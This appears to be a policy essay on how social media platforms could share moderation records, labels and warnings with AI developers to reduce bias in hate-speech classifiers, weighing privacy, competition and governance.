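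Something like this happened with the largest model that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They measured the size of the gap between how often a model picked an occupation when the sentence contained "he" and how often it did when the sentence contained "she". The Llama model's average gap fell from 22.0 percentage points to 9.9 when they asked it a direct question instead of letting it continue the text. Falcon's fell only from 29.5 to 28.2.

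A ten-point gap remains, and training models to follow instructions barely changed which occupations they linked with men or women. The more practical problem is that someone has to know what to fix. Dixon and colleagues' fix began with a list of identity words, and no such list exists for the many small features of a dialect. A large AI company can pay people to look for problems like these, but a small vendor may not, and the housing office that buys its classifier almost certainly won't.

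So "cannot fully repair" is too strong for developers with good test data and plenty of money, though it is fair for everyone else. Even well-funded developers would waste effort if each had to discover separately that a batch of posts had faulty labels, when the platform could have told them all at once.

### What do platforms know, and is it reliable?

*Access to Social Media Data for Public Interest Research* (Bundtzen and Schwieter, 2023) distinguishes what users post from what a platform records about it. Platforms know which posts they removed or demoted, which accounts they suspended and what tags their systems attached. Outsiders mostly see totals in transparency reports. Bundtzen and Schwieter quote the researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who pointed out that scientists can measure carbon dioxide without the oil industry's help but need Facebook to measure polarisation on Facebook.

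However, platforms do not have all the knowledge that labelling requires. The Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022) opens with a question from an Indian fact-checker who was helping to label extreme speech. In the state of Kerala, the right-wing group is a numerical minority that members of the communist party frequently attack online, and the fact-checker asked whether to label those attacks as speech against a minority. A platform can supply the whole thread and the history of the accounts, but the answer depends on local politics, which the fact-checker probably understands better than a moderator abroad.

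The more serious objection is that moderation records are themselves biased, since platforms rely partly on software like the Twitter abuse models that worried the company's own researchers. A developer who uses removed posts as examples of abuse will train a new classifier to repeat the platform's mistakes, and the labels will look trustworthy because they came from a professional moderation team. People outside the platforms can't tell how common these mistakes are. Bundtzen and Schwieter say researchers need platform records to find out, among other things, whether moderation disproportionately affects some groups.

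This is a good reason not to use removals directly as labels, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. For each removal, a platform could share the rule it applied, whether software or a person made the decision, and whether an appeal reversed it. People who speak a dialect could then check a sample of the removed posts written in it. If they judged 50 of 200 harmless, the error rate would be about 25%, give or take six percentage points. That is precise enough for a developer to drop or relabel the whole batch. Developers could also use the platform's mistakes to learn where classifiers go wrong.

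### Would sharing do more good than harm?

Moderation records are sensitive. A removed post may contain a victim's address, or something its author now regrets. A list of accounts suspended for extremism would interest the immigration agencies that already monitor social media, and it might include accounts suspended by mistake. Bundtzen and Schwieter want any access system to close loopholes that would let police, other government bodies or companies get the data without authorisation.

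Developers rarely need to know who wrote a post, so a platform can leave out account names and keep the most sensitive records on a protected computer. Some posts will still identify people, because users name themselves and each other. Platforms can share lists of hashes instead of the posts themselves, but hashes work poorly for text. Changing one letter changes the hash, and a developer can't tell from a match alone why someone objected to the post.

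Lawful speech is also at risk. If one platform wrongly labels a political joke as hate, the error affects its own users, but if every developer deletes whatever is on a shared list, the joke disappears from all their training data. Filters already remove harmless text by mistake, and the disagreements in the Indian pilot suggest that a shared list of hateful political posts would include many that some people wanted to promote. The best protection is to share each label with the reason for it and let each developer decide what to do.

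Nobody seems to have measured the benefit of showing labellers the context that platforms hold. Researchers could have people label the same posts twice, once from the text alone and once with the conversation and the moderator's reason. They could then train one classifier on each set of labels and compare false positives by group. With 20,000 posts, three labels per post in each condition and an illustrative price of ten cents a label, the labelling would cost $12,000. A platform that doubts the value of cooperating could run this experiment to find out.

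### Why would a platform agree?

Chakraborti and colleagues expect platforms to benefit from pooling their examples, because larger training sets generally make better classifiers, especially in regions that lack resources. A platform that licenses its posts might also be able to charge more for well-documented data. For Reddit, though, the extra income would be small compared with its advertising income.

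Cooperation could strengthen the biggest companies, which could write the shared standards to suit themselves and demand paperwork that small rivals couldn't afford. An agreement among competitors to withhold certain data might also raise questions under competition law. Publishing the labels and documentation for everyone on the same terms would address much of this, and would help small platforms most, since they can least afford to label posts themselves. Each company should still decide alone which data to sell or train on. Chan and colleagues' safeguards against capture would also help: disclosure of who funds the body, strict conflict-of-interest rules and regular checks by independent groups.

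A shared test set could even increase competition. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that companies report a "proactive detection rate" for their moderation but not how their classifiers perform on held-back examples. The proactive rate measures how much of the content a platform acts on was found before users reported it, so a company could score 99% while wrongly removing thousands of harmless posts.

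A shared training set is riskier than a shared test set. If every platform in India trained on the same labels and those labels were wrong about a group, its members would face the same error on every platform, as they would at five offices that bought the same classifier. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the test set and some of the labels while still collecting their own examples.

A company that trains models on its own platform's posts, as xAI and Meta do, has the least to gain from cooperation. It already has the moderation records, and sharing them would mainly help its rivals. It needs no licence that could carry conditions, and any warning from the platform to the developer would stay inside the company. Such a company might use its records well, but outsiders would have to rely on its own account of how it did so.

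As customers, governments have some influence over these companies. An agency could refuse to buy a model until the vendor let outsiders measure its false positives by dialect and religion. A large Pentagon contract gives a company much more reason to agree than the nominal price civilian agencies pay for Grok. For these companies, test results would be more useful to the public than shared data, because they show whether the company used what it knew. A legal duty could cover companies that don't sell to governments, but no major law imposes one yet, so this premise is the weakest of the five.

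### What cooperation could consist of

Cooperation need not begin with a large shared dataset. The table lists some possible forms, roughly from the easiest to the most contentious.

| Form | What the platform does | Main use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Tells developers when it finds faulty labels or closes an abusive forum | Developers retest their models | Developers ignore them |
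| Documentation | Describes each forum's rules, languages and rate of removals | Developers choose sources more carefully | The platform flatters itself |
| Outside checks | Lets researchers study removed posts on a protected computer | Researchers find bias in moderation | Cost and delay |
| Shared labels | Supplies posts with their context, the moderator's reason and any appeal | Developers train and test classifiers | Loss of privacy and repeated mistakes |
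| Withheld data | Leaves some posts out of what it licenses | Keeps illegal and private material out of models | Lawful speech disappears |

Warnings take few resources and expose almost nobody, so they are a sensible place to start, but they need some organising. LAION complains that it learned of the illegal images from a journalist one day before Stanford published its report, although by its account Stanford's researchers had known for weeks. Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. Data suppliers and developers could do the same, with a named contact on each side and a deadline for publication.

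A warning also has to reach people who already have the data. LAION published a list of the contents of its cleaned dataset so that anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is not on the list. The removed entries include millions of harmless links, which hide the few illegal ones from anyone looking for them. Deleting the entries does not fix models already trained on the old version, but their developers at least know to test them.

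A useful warning would reach the housing office through its classifier's vendor. Reddit might tell the vendor that moderators in several forums had wrongly removed posts in a particular dialect. The vendor would test its classifier on that dialect and tell its customers what it found. The office could then send flagged messages in that dialect straight to a clerk until the vendor fixed the problem.

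Platforms should be most cautious about withholding posts. Withholding makes sense for illegal images and for private details posted without permission. For a racist argument or a reclaimed slur, a label would usually be enough and do less damage, because developers can decide how to use a labeled post but can't restore one they never received.

### Who would decide

The Indian pilot relies on polling the public. This is appealing because moderation limits what everyone can say, but it works badly when a post targets a minority. If all 14 Hindus on the panel would leave a post up and all three of the others would remove it, a classifier trained to predict the spread of opinion would put the chance of "remove" at about 18%. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest moderating more leniently when people disagree, to keep political debate alive, so the post would probably stay up. A perfectly representative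 panel would not solve this, because only about one Indian in seven is Muslim.

Other projects have consulted the people most likely to be targets. *AI safety benchmark dataset* describes a panel of 24 people from India. Some belonged to or worked with communities that often face hatred over caste, religion, disability or sexuality, and others were experts in predicting malicious behaviour. *Ethical Scaling* comes from AI4Dignity, a project which stressed that communities should help to identify and label extreme speech in their own languages, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Such panels can recognise insults that a random sample of people would miss. But organisers choose the members, and an activist who speaks for a community may not share the views of most people in it.

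The organisers can avoid some of this conflict by asking separate questions. Speakers of the dialect should judge what a phrase means to the people who use it, which is largely a question of fact. Whether a model should learn from a harsh attack on a religion is a political question, so a broader panel should decide it. That panel should publish its votes by group, so that an overall average does not hide a post that alarms only Muslims. Legislators and courts should decide what is illegal.

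Platforms should supply evidence for these decisions but not make the final decision, since they would often be judging their own moderators. The public bodies that buy the classifiers shouldn't make it either, because a police force, for example, has an interest in what counts as a threat. Bundtzen and Schwieter recommend an independent body between platforms, researchers and regulators, with enough technical staff to judge requests for data and with transparency rules of its own. This body could also run the panels and pay their members, who shouldn't be expected to read abuse about their own communities all day for nothing.

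A right to complain would help people who know that a dataset describes them unfairly, but most of those affected will never know. The children in the photographs that Human Rights Watch reported had no realistic way to find themselves among 5.85 billion links. An independent body would have to search on their behalf.
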